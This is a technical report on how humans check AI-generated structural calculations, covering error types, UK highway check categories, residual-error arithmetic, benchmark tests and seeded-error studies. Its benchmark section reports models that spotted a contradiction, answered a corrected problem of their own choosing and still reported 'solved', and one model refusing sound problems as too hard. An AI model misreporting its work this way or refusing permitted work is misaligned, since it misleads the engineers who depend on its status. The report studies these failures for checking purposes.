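# Human Checking of AI-Generated Engineering Calculations: Error Detection, Residual Error and Review Cost

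## Engineering calculations and the arithmetic of checking them

Engineering calculations are the written working that shows whether a proposed structure can carry its loads within the limits of a design code. Each one usually settles something small, such as the size of a beam or the number of bolts in a connection, and a single building can need hundreds. Traditionally, one engineer writes the calculation, by hand or with software, and another checks it before anyone builds from it. Engineers now also ask large language models, AI systems that generate text and code from written requests, to draft this working. A draft can take minutes, but checking it still takes a person's time. The checker has to decide how much to check and how, and needs some idea of how many errors will remain.

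### A calculation package for one beam

A calculation package is the set of inputs, assumptions, formulas, results and code references that justifies one design decision. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* contains a short one for a 15 m steel roof beam. The beam is simply supported, meaning it rests on a support at each end and its ends are free to rotate.

The package starts with loads. The beam carries a strip of roof 6 m wide. Roofing at 0.30 kN/m² and the beam's own weight of 0.65 kN/m give a permanent load of 2.45 kN per metre of beam (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg). Infosteel adds snow at 3.60 kN/m and, as a separate case, wind suction at 3.00 kN/m upwards. Load factors allow for uncertainty by multiplying permanent load by 1.35 and variable load, such as snow, by 1.5. The Joint Research Centre (2022), the European Commission's science service, uses the same factors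 in its own beam calculation, taking them from the standard BS EN 1990 and its UK National Annex. For the roof beam, the design load is 1.35 × 2.45 + 1.5 × 3.60 = 8.71 kN/m.

The bending moment measures the load's bending effect on the beam. For a uniform load w on a simply supported span L, it peaks at mid-span at wL²/8, which gives 8.71 × 15² / 8 = 245 kNm. The beam's resistance is the steel's strength multiplied by the section modulus, a property of the cross-section. The strength, 235 N/mm², comes from a table in the steel code EN 1993-1-1. Choosing the modulus requires another table, because thin plates buckle before the steel reaches its full strength. Infosteel compares the proportions of the flange and web with the code's limits (4.79 against 9, and 38.49 against 72) and finds that the section is in class 1, the most favourable. Class 1 permits the larger "plastic" modulus of 1,307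 cm³, which gives a resistance of 307 kNm. The bending moment is 80% of this value, but sideways buckling between restraints can lower the resistance.

Deflection needs a separate check, since a beam can be strong enough and still sag too much. The standard formula, 5wL⁴/(384EI), gives 49 mm under the unfactored snow load and 82 mm when the permanent load is added. A common type of limit, span/250 for the snow deflection, would allow 60 mm. Some packages replace this step with a limit on the ratio of span to effective depth. The Joint Research Centre's beam, for example, may span at most 20 times its effective depth, or 8.20 m, and it spans 4.21 m.

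### Where an error can enter

Some errors are visible in the written calculation. If the design load of 8.71 kN/m is miscopied as 8.17 on the next line, the moment comes out at 230 kNm instead of 245, and anyone who repeats the multiplication will find the slip. Unit errors vary widely in size. Confusing two units of section modulus can put the resistance out by a factor of a thousand, which few readers would miss. An error in the beam's own weight is harder to notice. The section has a mass of 66.3 kg per metre, which Infosteel multiplies by 9.81 to get a force. Without that step, the own weight falls from 0.65 to 0.07 kN/m and the design moment drops to 223 kNm, which still looks reasonable.

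A reader can also spot a wrong clause, but only with the code open. The plastic modulus is right for the roof beam because the section passed the classification test. For a section with more slender plates, the same line could be wrong, and the calculation might have to use the smaller elastic modulus (1,156 cm³ for this beam) instead. Language models sometimes make a cruder error and invent clauses and formulas, as the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* warns.

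Other errors cannot be detected from the sheet alone. Suppose the snow load for the site should have been 0.90 kN/m² and the author wrote 0.60. Every later line follows correctly from the wrong value, but the true design moment is 321 kNm, which exceeds the beam's capacity of 307 kNm. A reader can find the error only by checking the load against the snow map.

The author can also choose the wrong model of the structure. The formula wL²/8 applies to a beam whose ends rotate freely. If the ends are fixed rigidly into heavy supports, the largest moment is wL²/12, here 163 kNm, which is a third less. An author who assumes rigid ends for a beam that sits on simple brackets has used a correct textbook formula but understated the moment, and a reader needs the connection drawings to find the error. The author must also decide where the beam is restrained sideways. In another Infosteel example, the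 beam is restrained only at its supports, and its bending resistance has to include an exact calculation of the moment at which it twists and buckles. An engineer who counts on restraint that the roof does not provide will overestimate the beam's strength.

An omitted case is the hardest error to see because there is no line to check. The roof beam has a second load combination, in which wind suction lifts the roof. The permanent load of 2.45 kN/m, taken without an enlarging factor, acts against 1.5 × 3.00 = 4.50 kN/m upwards, leaving a net uplift of 2.05 kN/m. The moment is only 58 kNm, but it bends the beam the other way and compresses the bottom flange, which roofing fixed to the top flange may not hold in place. A package that omits this combination can still be correct in every line. Authors can help by stating what they left out. For example, the sheet for Infosteel's unrestrained beam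 includes a note that it omits the check for shear buckling of the web.

### Four ways to check

In a self-check, the author reviews their own calculation. This is cheap, and the author knows its weak points, but someone who misread the snow map once may well misread it again.

In an overview check, the reviewer judges whether the method and final answer are plausible, without following each line. For the roof beam, a reviewer might round the load to 9 kN/m, get about 250 kNm in a few seconds, and accept 245 as about the right size. They might also notice that the beam is slender, at 400 mm deep for a span of 15 m, and ask to see the deflection. This check catches the thousandfold unit error, but the reviewer would probably accept the 223 kNm.

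A detailed check is a line-by-line review of a calculation produced by another person or system. It suits arithmetic, units and clause references, because the sheet shows what the reviewer needs to check them. But the reviewer follows the author's method, and so can easily accept the snow load as given and overlook uplift if the author did.

An independent recalculation starts from the original design data and does not follow the first calculation. The second engineer has to look up the snow load, choose the end conditions and list the load cases, so this check can catch errors that are not visible in the original calculation sheet. Somebody still has to find out which answer is wrong when the two differ, and matching answers can both be wrong if they rely on the same outdated drawing.

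Published calculations usually show that someone checked them but give little detail about how. Infosteel's sheets have "Made by" and "Checked by" boxes, which for the roof beam contain two sets of initials dated a month apart. Brettle and Smith (2009) prepared a book of worked steel examples and name two other engineers who checked it. Both records are consistent with anything from a quick overview to a full recalculation.

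### The UK highway categories

A client may prescribe who checks the calculations for structures whose failure would endanger the public. The UK's Design Manual for Roads and Bridges (DMRB), the set of standards for motorways and trunk roads, does this in CG 300, National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025). According to Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures*, most highway authorities use the process, although each may have its own guidance on when and how to apply it.

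The procedure dates from the early 1970s, when bridges at Yarra in Australia, Milford Haven in Wales, Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria failed during erection. After the Merrison report on these failures, the British government continued to examine design criteria and methods. It did not examine the computations itself, but required a certificate of independent check for them. CG 300 now sorts structures into four categories. The definitions below come from the February 2025 version, which National Highways has since replaced.

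| Category | Examples of structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m; retaining walls that hold back 1.5 to 2.5 m of ground; no departures from the standards | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Single simply supported or integral spans from 5 m to under 20 m, with a skew below 25°; retaining walls from 2.5 m to under 7 m; no departures from the standards | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
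| 2 | Whatever does not fit categories 0, 1 or 3 | A check team independent of the design team, possibly within the same organisation |
| 3 | Complex structures, such as those with spans over 50 m, a skew over 45°, moving parts, suspension systems, post-tensioned concrete or novel design | A check team from a separate organisation, which the approval authority must accept |

The approval authority can move a structure to a higher or lower category based on the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and whole-life cost. An ordinary bridge with the same 15 m span as the roof beam would normally fall into Category 1, and a colleague in the same office could check it.

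Higher check categories require more separation between checker and designer, but the way they work stays much the same. CG 300 in effect requires independent recalculation, because the checker's models and analysis must be independent of the designer's and the two may not exchange calculation sheets. The clause makes no exception for the lower categories. The checker and designer may compare results as they go, and they need not use the same method of analysis.

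For most structures above Category 0, the designer and checker share one document, the "approval in principle", which records the agreed criteria before detailed design begins. A wrong assumption in it therefore reaches both calculations. National Highways partly protects against this by requiring both parties to sign the document, the approval authority to appraise it, and the checker to report anything in it that needs to change. The authority does not review calculations, even if the designer sends them. The clauses on checking specify who does the work and how independent the two parties must be, but give no figure for the share of errors that any of these arrangements finds.

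### Counting what a check leaves behind

The base error rate, q, is the share of results that contain a consequential error before anyone checks them. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a check finds an error that is present. The false alarm rate, a, is the probability that a check flags a correct result. The residual error rate is the share of results that still contain an error after checking and correction.

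Take 1,000 results with q = 5% and d = 70%. Fifty are wrong. The check catches 35 of them and 15 escape. If engineers correct the 35, all 1,000 results go forward with 15 errors among them, and the residual error rate is

q(1 − d) = 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%.

If they discard the 35 instead, 965 results remain and the rate is 15/965 = 1.55%. In general, the rate after discarding is q(1 − d)/(1 − qd). The difference hardly matters when the error rate q is low, but it grows as q increases.

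The first formula assumes that every correction works. If one repair in seven fails, five of the 35 results remain wrong and the residual error rate rises to 2%. With a = 10%, the check also flags 95 of the 950 correct results, so only 27% of the 130 flagged results are wrong. Investigating the other 95 adds time and cost to the review, but it introduces no errors unless someone changes a correct result to a wrong one. If engineers discard all flagged results, they keep 870, and the 15 undetected errors make up 1.7% of them.

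Halving q reduces the residual rate as much as halving the share of errors that the check misses. Either lowering q to 2.5% or raising d to 85% brings the rate down to 0.75%. A second check would also reduce it, by an amount that depends on whether the two checkers tend to miss the same errors.

The detection rate, d, is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 50 errors are visible on the calculation sheet and the other 20 are wrong inputs, wrong models and omitted cases. A detailed check that finds 90% of the visible errors and 40% of the others catches 27 and 8, so d is still 70%, but 12 of the 15 errors it misses are not visible on the sheet. Now suppose the same reviewer checks work from a source that rarely makes arithmetic mistakes but often misjudges the problem, with 10 visible errors and 40 of the other kind. The reviewer catches 9 and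 16, so d falls to 50% and the residual rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, even though the error rate, q, is unchanged and the reviewer is just as careful. A detection rate measured on one author's errors therefore may not hold for another's, particularly when the new author is a machine.

### What counts as an error

The definition of q does not specify which errors are "consequential". The strictest threshold includes any deviation from the correct answer, but even this needs a tolerance for rounding, since the roof beam's design load is 8.7075 kN/m before rounding. Another includes only unsafe deviations, which overstate resistance or understate load. A third includes only errors that change the design decision.

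In the roof beam example, whether an error is unsafe does not determine whether it changes the design decision. Writing 8.17 for 8.71 is unsafe but does not change the choice of beam, because the wrong moment of 230 kNm and the correct one of 245 kNm are both well within the resistance of 307 kNm. Using the elastic modulus lowers the resistance to 272 kNm, which errs on the safe side and also leaves the beam unchanged. Too low a snow load does change the decision, since the correct moment of 321 kNm calls for a stronger beam. That moment exceeds the resistance by only about 4%, and the load factors leave a margin, so the weaker beam might well stand for decades, but it still fails the code. The reverse mistake, using 0.90 where 0.60 was right, also changes the decision, but it wastes steel without creating danger.

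The choice of what counts as an error can affect the calculated rates more than anything else. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 results, 120 deviate in some way, 50 deviate on the unsafe side and 20 would change the size of a member. A reviewer finds 60, 35 and 18 of these respectively. Counting every deviation gives a base error rate of 12%, a detection rate of 50% and a residual rate of 6%. Counting only unsafe deviations gives 5%, 70% and 1.5%, and counting only those that would change the size of a member gives 2%, 90% and 0.2%. The residual rates differ by a factor of 30 for the same batch and the same reviewer.

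There is no general way to convert an error rate from one error threshold to another. The conversion requires the size and direction of each error and the design's spare margin, which a published percentage doesn't include. Error rates also depend on the unit being counted. If a package has 30 lines and errors fall on them independently, an error rate of 0.17% per line means that about 5% of packages contain an error. Rates per line and per result can therefore differ about thirtyfold even under the same definition of an error.

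## Benchmark tests: how often AI calculations are wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. The share that an AI system gets wrong is the closest thing to a measured base error rate, although the problems are tidier than those engineers face at work. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 language models mechanics problems as plain text between 28 September and 1 October 2026. The models had no calculator, analysis program or internet access.

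### Standard and harder problems

The standard set contains 52 problems on 13 topics, such as a beam on an elastic foundation or a truss with one heated member. Yang and Wang took them from the hardest tenth of a much larger pool, without looking at any model's score. An answer counts as correct only if every number in it is within 1% of the key. Four of the 13 models tested solved all 52 problems: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6-Astra from OpenAI. Seven more solved at least 45, so their error rates were between 2% and 13%. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, solved 13, and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, solved 11.

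The harder set has 25 problems from five families, each of which combines two kinds of behaviour that textbook methods usually treat separately. The families cover a steel beam that partly yields while its middle support settles, a beam on ground that can push up on it but cannot pull it down, a thin arched strip that snaps through to the other side, a turbine disk in a spin test, and a disk shrunk onto a shaft. Each problem asks for five or six quantities, and one wrong quantity makes the whole answer wrong. The tolerance is again 1%, rising to at most 5% for quantities that are sensitive to small changes in the data.

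Scores on this set ran from 0 to 25. The seven best models got 10 of 175 answers wrong, or about 6%, close to the 5% in the previous section's worked example. The next five models got 36% wrong, and Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b solved none of the problems. Few of the wrong answers were near misses. When Yang and Wang widened every tolerance fivefold, no model got more than four additional problems right.

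Twenty-five problems are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. A model that answers 23 correctly could have a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 25%, and by the same method, even a model that answers 52 out of 52 correctly could have a rate of up to 7%. The answer keys, however, are unusually reliable. Two independent solvers had to agree on each number to one part in a million, and a separate analysis program confirmed results in three of the five harder families. Many benchmarks lack such checks. Yang and Wang cite an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions, that revised almost half of its items.

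### Impossible problems marked as solved

The most useful part of the study for a checker is its test of problems with no valid answer. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of problems from the five harder families. One version in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single value or assumption that makes the situation impossible. The prompt gave no hint that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a problem as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

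One pair of problems describes a 7.8 m beam lying on ground that can push up on it but can't hold it down. A 510 kN load near the right end tips the beam and raises the left end by 3.49 mm. In the sound version, a gauge at the left end shows this rise. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the same end 2.84 mm lower than before, which contradicts the rest of the problem. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then disregarded the reading, calculated the beam with its left end lifted and answered "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on it.

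The table gives the results for all 14 models. Its last column comes from a separate set of 20 flawed problems on the standard topics.

| Model | Harder problems solved (of 25) | Impossible versions rejected (of 30) | Flawed standard problems rejected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 16 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 15 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 13 |
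| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | not run |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Models that solve more problems are not always better at rejecting impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved three more of the harder problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected 7 impossible versions, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. Models rarely rejected sound versions, and ten of the 14 never did. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of the 30 sound versions. Its only stated reason each time was that the calculations were too hard to do by hand.

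Yang and Wang closely examined three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, which together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mention the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then answered a corrected problem of its own choosing, and in the last it returned a number that fits no possible state of the beam. AI raters, not human experts, sorted the replies, although comparing the returned numbers with the answer keys supports the count of 11. Eight of the 12 cases involve the contradictory gauge, so the results reflect one type of conflict more than flawed problems in general.

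All 12 look like finished work to someone who reads only the final status. If the gauge was faulty, the numbers are right and no harm follows. But if the gauge was right, something else in the description must be wrong, perhaps the stiffness of the ground or the position of a load, and the numbers don't describe the beam on site. An engineer could find out which with a phone call, but only if they knew to ask. Checking the status alone would therefore detect none of these 12 flaws, while a careful reader of the full replies could have found them all.

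Six of the 11 corrected answers disclosed the change in the answer format's reason field, and the other five disclosed it only in the running text. Software that copies only the structured part of the answer into a calculation sheet would lose those five disclosures, even if it copied the reason field.

Reading the full text helps less with older models. Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw in only 8 of its 23 failures, and in 5 of those 8 it still gave numbers for the impossible state. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran the calculation that exposes the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A reader would have to follow the mechanics to notice the mistake.

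The flawed standard problems are probably closer to what an office sees. They include missing data, contradictory data and supports that leave the structure free to move. The seven models that did best on the harder set failed to reject the flawed problem in 43 of 140 replies (31%), and the AI raters found that 25 of those 43 replies neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. If 50 of every 1,000 briefs had such a flaw, models with that failure rate would accept about 15 of them, not counting mistakes in the calculations themselves. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, which had solved every sound standard problem, accepted 6 and 4 of the 20 flawed ones.

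A small change to the answer form made a large difference. Yang and Wang retested four Anthropic models with a form that offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. With the new form, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 and 9 in parallel runs with the old form. But the number of sound problems solved fell from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5. An office that rewrites its prompt template may therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, and should measure both.

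### The same request, different answers

Repeated runs of the same model can differ widely. GPT-6-Sol solved 23 of the 25 harder problems in its first run, but over three runs it solved 16 every time, eight only some of the time, and one never. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in every run. A person comparing GPT-6-Sol's three runs would have had reason to recheck the eight problems with inconsistent results, but this comparison can't reveal an error that recurs in every run.

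The results for impossible problems varied even more. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 in its first three runs, but only 12 in a new run about a day after the first round of tests. The prompts and the model's name had not changed, and the model solved 28 of the sound versions, compared with 29 before. Yang and Wang cannot tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its normal variation is wider than three runs could show. Either way, a checker who planned around the best run would have expected one accepted flaw in 30 problems, while the worst run produced 18.

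### Systems that call analysis software

In most recent engineering systems, the language model reads the problem and writes instructions for an analysis program, which solves the equations. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a structural component fails. This probability must come from solver code that has run, and if the code crashes, the system reports the crash instead of a number. The paper lists 18 earlier systems for engineering and construction tasks, 14 of which execute code. One of the other four is for foundation design calculations.

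An early example of the approach is a beam-analysis agent that runs on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Plane frames followed in 2025, when a group at the University of Miami built a chain of five agents (separate calls to the language model, each with one task) on the same Llama model. The chain averaged 91% correct on 20 frames with three or five bays, but only 60% on one of the five-bay frames. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, reorganised the agents, divided the work between Llama and gpt-oss-120b, and added conventional code that checks for duplicate joints and unconnected members. They ran each of the 20 frames ten times and had two failures in 200 runs, each on a different frame. Their description of the benchmark gives no numerical tolerance. Accuracy was 80% on a larger frame with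 ten bays and up to ten storeys.

In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), much of the same group, went on to test ten irregular three-dimensional building frames of up to seven storeys, again with ten runs each. They built reference models by hand in SAP2000, a commercial analysis program, and counted a run as correct only if every monitored result was within 1% of the reference. Average accuracy was 90%, with no frame below 80%, so about one run in ten was wrong. In the failed runs, the system had given columns the section properties of beams, left some floor areas without properties, omitted loads or added loads that nobody had specified. A model with a missing load will usually still run and produce a complete set of forces, so the error may not be obvious from the output.

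For comparison, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the whole SAP2000 file for the same ten frames in one go. Both scored 0%, but most of the failures produced no results at all, because SAP2000 could open only 4% of the GPT files and 47% of the Gemini files. A file that does not open wastes time but cannot lead to a wrong beam on a drawing, so the agents' 10% failure rate, though lower, is more dangerous.

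These results also show that the error rate depends on the whole system, not just the language model inside it. In Yang and Wang's tests, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of 52 standard problems and none of the harder ones. The same model lays out the geometry in both of the frame systems above. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but much of the gain must come from giving the model small steps, checking them with ordinary code and leaving the equations to a solver. When Geng and colleagues merged the two agents that write the SAP2000 file into one, accuracy on the three frames they tested fell from 80–90% to zero.

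### A 98.6% that is not an accuracy

The systems for frames analyse a structure whose members the user has already chosen. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the members itself. The language model proposes a design, a finite-element program calculates the forces and deflections, and a checking program compares them with limits for deflection, stress and slenderness. If the design breaks a limit, the language model receives a list of the violations, the size of each excess and an instruction such as "deepen the section". It then tries again, up to ten times.

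The test covers 44 design tasks (beams, trusses and frames) with ten runs each. Luo and colleagues report that compliance rose from 56.8% without the repair loop to 98.6% with it. The 98.6% is the share of the 440 runs that ended with no violations according to the system's own checking program. Six runs failed, all of them on frames, and the system correctly labelled them as failures instead of passing them on. The 98.6% was not checked against an answer key, and Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison with registered engineers to future work.

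For example, with the roof beam from the previous section, the checking program would have used the same wrong snow load and found no violation, so the run would have counted towards the 98.6%. The system shows the user the geometry and loads before it starts the analysis, and a person might catch the error then, but in the experiment a script confirmed these screens automatically.

Two further details weaken the figure. Luo and colleagues switched off the random element in the model's output, and the scores for single-pass designs were then identical across repeats, so the 440 runs are closer to 44 observations than to 440. The starting designs are also described inconsistently. One table lists eight simply supported beams as undersized at the start, but another shows every simply supported beam passing without repair.

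As the loop trimmed material that the limits did not require, the average of the lowest safety factor in each design fell from 10.4 to 6.7. This side effect matters for checking because, although the trimming is sensible when the inputs are right, it leaves less spare strength to absorb a mistake in them.

### Five kinds of error

The mistakes in these tests fall into four groups: wrong arithmetic, textbook shortcuts, wrong structural models and wrong inputs. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns about a fifth, invented clauses. Analysis software deals well with arithmetic errors and less well with the other four groups.

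Calling a solver removes most arithmetic errors, because a solver does not make arithmetic mistakes partway through a long calculation. Some errors remain in the preparation of the solver's input. In one of Geng and colleagues' trials with Llama alone, a frame had storeys of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m, which puts the top three floors at 12, 14 and 15 m. The model placed them at 13, 16 and 18 m. OpenSeesPy, the analysis program in that system, would accept these heights because a taller building is also valid input. Using ordinary code for these additions too would prevent such errors.

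Seven of Sonnet 5's 12 wrong answers on the harder set came from textbook shortcuts, methods that work for simple cases but fail for the one at hand. For the arched strip, the common shortcut assumes a single, simple buckled shape. In one trial problem, it came within 0.3% of the correct force but missed the bending moment at the clamped ends by 68%. An overview check of the force would have missed this error, and a second model may well take the same shortcut. Software removes the error only if the analysis includes the behaviour that the shortcut leaves out. In their own check of the strip, Yang and Wang had to build in a slight asymmetry so that the simulated strip could buckle to one side.

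Software gives even less protection against a wrong structural model, because it solves whatever structure it receives. GPT-5.4 misread one building with an open atrium and removed all five bays of the middle row instead of three. Automatic checks can find a loose joint or a duplicate member, but not an oversized atrium, because the building is still geometrically sound. The same problem arises with the beam on ground that cannot pull. If someone models the ground with ordinary springs, which pull as well as push, the software will give a precise answer for a model that doesn't match the actual beam.

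Wrong inputs cause most of the reported failures of the 3D-frame system, and a solver cannot detect them. If a load is missing, a column is given a beam section, or a gauge reading is accepted even though it contradicts the rest of the data, the resulting calculation is valid but solves the wrong problem. A program can in principle check that every floor has a load, but it needs an independent source to check that the load is right for the site.

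The tests provide the least evidence about invented clauses. Yang and Wang's problems involve mechanics, not design codes. Luo and colleagues write the limits into the checking program, where the language model cannot alter them, and retrieve passages from two Chinese standards so that a reader can trace each violation to a clause. Writing the limits into the program should prevent invented limits in the checks it runs, but does not help with checks that nobody programmed. When they removed the retrieval step, all nine tasks in that trial still passed, so the citations make the result easier to follow but not more correct. They did not count wrong citations.

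Tool use mainly removes mistakes that a line-by-line check finds easily, so a larger share of the remaining errors can be found only by consulting the original drawings and site data. In the previous section's invented example, a similar shift lowered the same reviewer's detection rate from 70% to 50%. None of these benchmarks measured that effect, but the failures they report suggest it.

### Why a benchmark score is not an office's error rate

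Benchmark problems are written to be clear and complete. Yang and Wang excluded any harder problem whose wording allowed two readings with noticeably different answers. The descriptions of the 3D frames follow a template that gives every gridline, storey height, load and section property. Finding those values is a large part of the work in an office, where drawings, emails and site reports may disagree. In these tests, the system never has to read a drawing or handle a change to the brief halfway through a calculation.

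Two of the studies tested untidy requests to some extent. Geng and colleagues had three architecture students describe a plane frame in their own words, and the system got all ten runs right for each. This is encouraging, but three descriptions, all of them complete, are not much evidence. Luo and colleagues wrote 33 awkward requests, with vague wording, contradictions or missing values. Three failed at first, and all 33 passed after the developers fixed the causes. The retest shows that the fixes worked on requests the developers had already seen, but it gives little evidence of how the system would handle new ones.

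Other features of the tests lower the scores instead. The standard problems come from the hardest tenth of their pool, and Yang and Wang kept most of the harder families because Sonnet 5 had failed trial versions of them. The calculations for an ordinary roof beam are much easier than either. Some benchmark errors also would not matter in an office. An answer that is 2% out usually counts as wrong, but a 2% error in the moment would not change the size of the roof beam. The published scores also do not separate errors on the unsafe side from errors on the safe side. It is therefore hard to tell even whether a given score overstates or understates accuracy on routine work.

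The problems also need indisputable answers, which much of a real calculation package lacks. For example, how far a roof restrains a beam sideways is partly a matter of judgement, and two competent engineers may differ. A benchmark has to leave such questions out or settle them in the problem statement, and then it no longer tests whether the system would have asked about them.

Finally, the samples are smaller than the number of runs suggests. Two hundred runs on 20 frames, all with the same type of loading and the same fixed supports, show how consistently a system handles those frames. They give much less information about a different frame, such as one with a cantilever or diagonal bracing. Geng and colleagues' plane-frame system cannot model either feature.

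## Seeded-error experiments: what engineers catch in each other's calculations

A detection rate is harder to measure than a base error rate, because after an ordinary check nobody knows how many errors are left. Experimenters therefore plant errors in a calculation, usually called seeded errors, and count how many the engineers who check it find.

Seeded-error experiments on structural calculations are few and old. Between 1982 and 1987, the Australian researchers Melchers and Stewart studied self-checks, detailed checks and overview checks. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) fitted mathematical models to the results. Robert Bea summarised the detection rates in the Ship Structure Committee's *Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability of Marine Structures* (1994). He also cited Lind's 1986 conclusion that there was hardly any objective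 evidence on how well measures against human error work.

### Wind loads with planted errors

In their survey of detailed checking, reported in 1985, the two researchers gave practising structural engineers a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame, with several errors planted in it. According to Bea, these included wrong arithmetic, wrong values from tables, miscopied numbers, misread code clauses and loads in the wrong direction. A careful reader could find most of these from the calculation sheet and a copy of the code. The researchers compared the share of errors found with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time the engineer spent.

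Engineers who spent 30 to 40 minutes checking found about 80% of the errors. Detection rose with time along an S-shaped curve. In the first minutes, the checker is mostly working out what the structure is and how the author has approached it, and finds few errors. The checker then goes through the steps one by one and finds most of the errors. After that, the checker finds fewer and fewer errors with each extra minute.

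A logistic curve, a standard formula for an S shape, shows what this means for the residual error rate. Suppose the detection rate after t minutes is

d(t) = 0.85 / (1 + e^(−(t − 18)/6)).

Here 0.85 is the ceiling that detection approaches, 18 minutes is when it reaches half that ceiling, and 6 minutes controls how steep the curve is. These values are illustrative, not those Stewart and Melchers fitted, but they give 80% detection at 35 minutes, in line with the survey. For 1,000 results, 50 of them wrong before the check, the curve gives the following.

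| Checking time per result | Detection rate | Wrong results missed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 18% | 41 |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 25 |
| 35 minutes | 80% | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 85% | 8 |

Cutting the check from 35 minutes to 20 raises the number of missed errors from 10 to 25, while extending it to an hour catches only two more. The beginning of the S-curve matters most for a hurried reviewer. In a simpler model, the checker finds a fixed share of the remaining errors every minute. If that model also reaches 80% at 35 minutes, it predicts that the checker finds 37% of the errors in the first 10 minutes, about twice as many as the S-curve predicts. Melchers and Stewart concluded from their data that the models then in the literature were too simple.

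The 30 to 40 minutes apply to the task in the survey. A longer package would need more time, and a familiar one perhaps less. If the engineers chose how long to spend, those who took 40 minutes may have been more careful in general, so requiring a hastier colleague to spend 40 minutes might not produce the same 80%.

### Large errors and small ones

Larger errors were easier to find in the detailed check. Bea gives a detection rate of 60% to 80% at an error magnitude of 200%, but does not say how the magnitude is calculated. Stewart's later work defines it as the wrong value divided by the right one, so 200% would mean the wrong value was twice the right one. If it is instead the difference between the two as a percentage of the right value, the wrong value was three times the right one. Either way, a practising engineer who was looking for errors missed 20% to 40% of those that large.

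Most of the mistakes in the first section's roof beam calculation are much smaller. Writing 8.17 for 8.71 changes the load by 6%. The wrong snow load is a third too low and makes the bending moment 24% too low. If the detection rate falls steadily as errors get smaller, it should be below 60% for these errors, although Bea gives no figure for this range.

The slip in the beam's own weight shows why it was sensible to record an error's effect on the design as well as its size. The slip makes the own weight 89% too low, which is a gross error to anyone who looks at that line. But it makes the moment only 9% too low, so a reviewer who looks mainly at the final answer sees a small error or none.

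If checkers find large errors more often than small ones, the errors that remain will be smaller on average than the original errors. A check with a modest detection rate may therefore improve safety more than you would expect from the rate alone. In the roof beam, though, a 24% shortfall in the moment is enough to change the design decision, and a structure with less spare capacity would be sensitive to even smaller errors.

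### Missing steps

Bea reports that engineers detected errors of omission, where the author failed to do something, at less than a tenth of the rate for errors of commission, where the author did something wrongly. If the detection rate for errors of commission is 80%, the rate for errors of omission is below 8%.

Suppose that 40 of 50 wrong results contain an error of commission and 10 contain an omission. With detection rates of 80% and 8%, the checker finds 32 errors of commission and about one omission, or 66% of all the errors. Nine of the 17 remaining errors are omissions, so their share rises from a fifth before the check to more than half afterwards. The roof beam's missing uplift combination would be one of these omissions, as would the unapplied loads in the AI-generated frame models of the previous section.

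The figure for omissions is less well supported than the one for ordinary errors, because the surveys mainly covered errors of commission. It is plausible that checkers catch a smaller share of omissions, because an omission leaves no line to check.

The research also produced error rates for different design tasks, and those for loads again stand out. Bea's table gives about 1.3% for looking up a value in a table and 1.5% for interpreting the code, but 10% for load directions, 42% for load combinations and 80% for load reduction factors. The last two may rest on very few answers, since the printed values, 0.4167 and 0.8000, match 5 errors in 12 answers and 4 in 5. If they are even roughly right, choosing the loads deserves more of a checker's time than the multiplication that follows.

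### Checking one's own work

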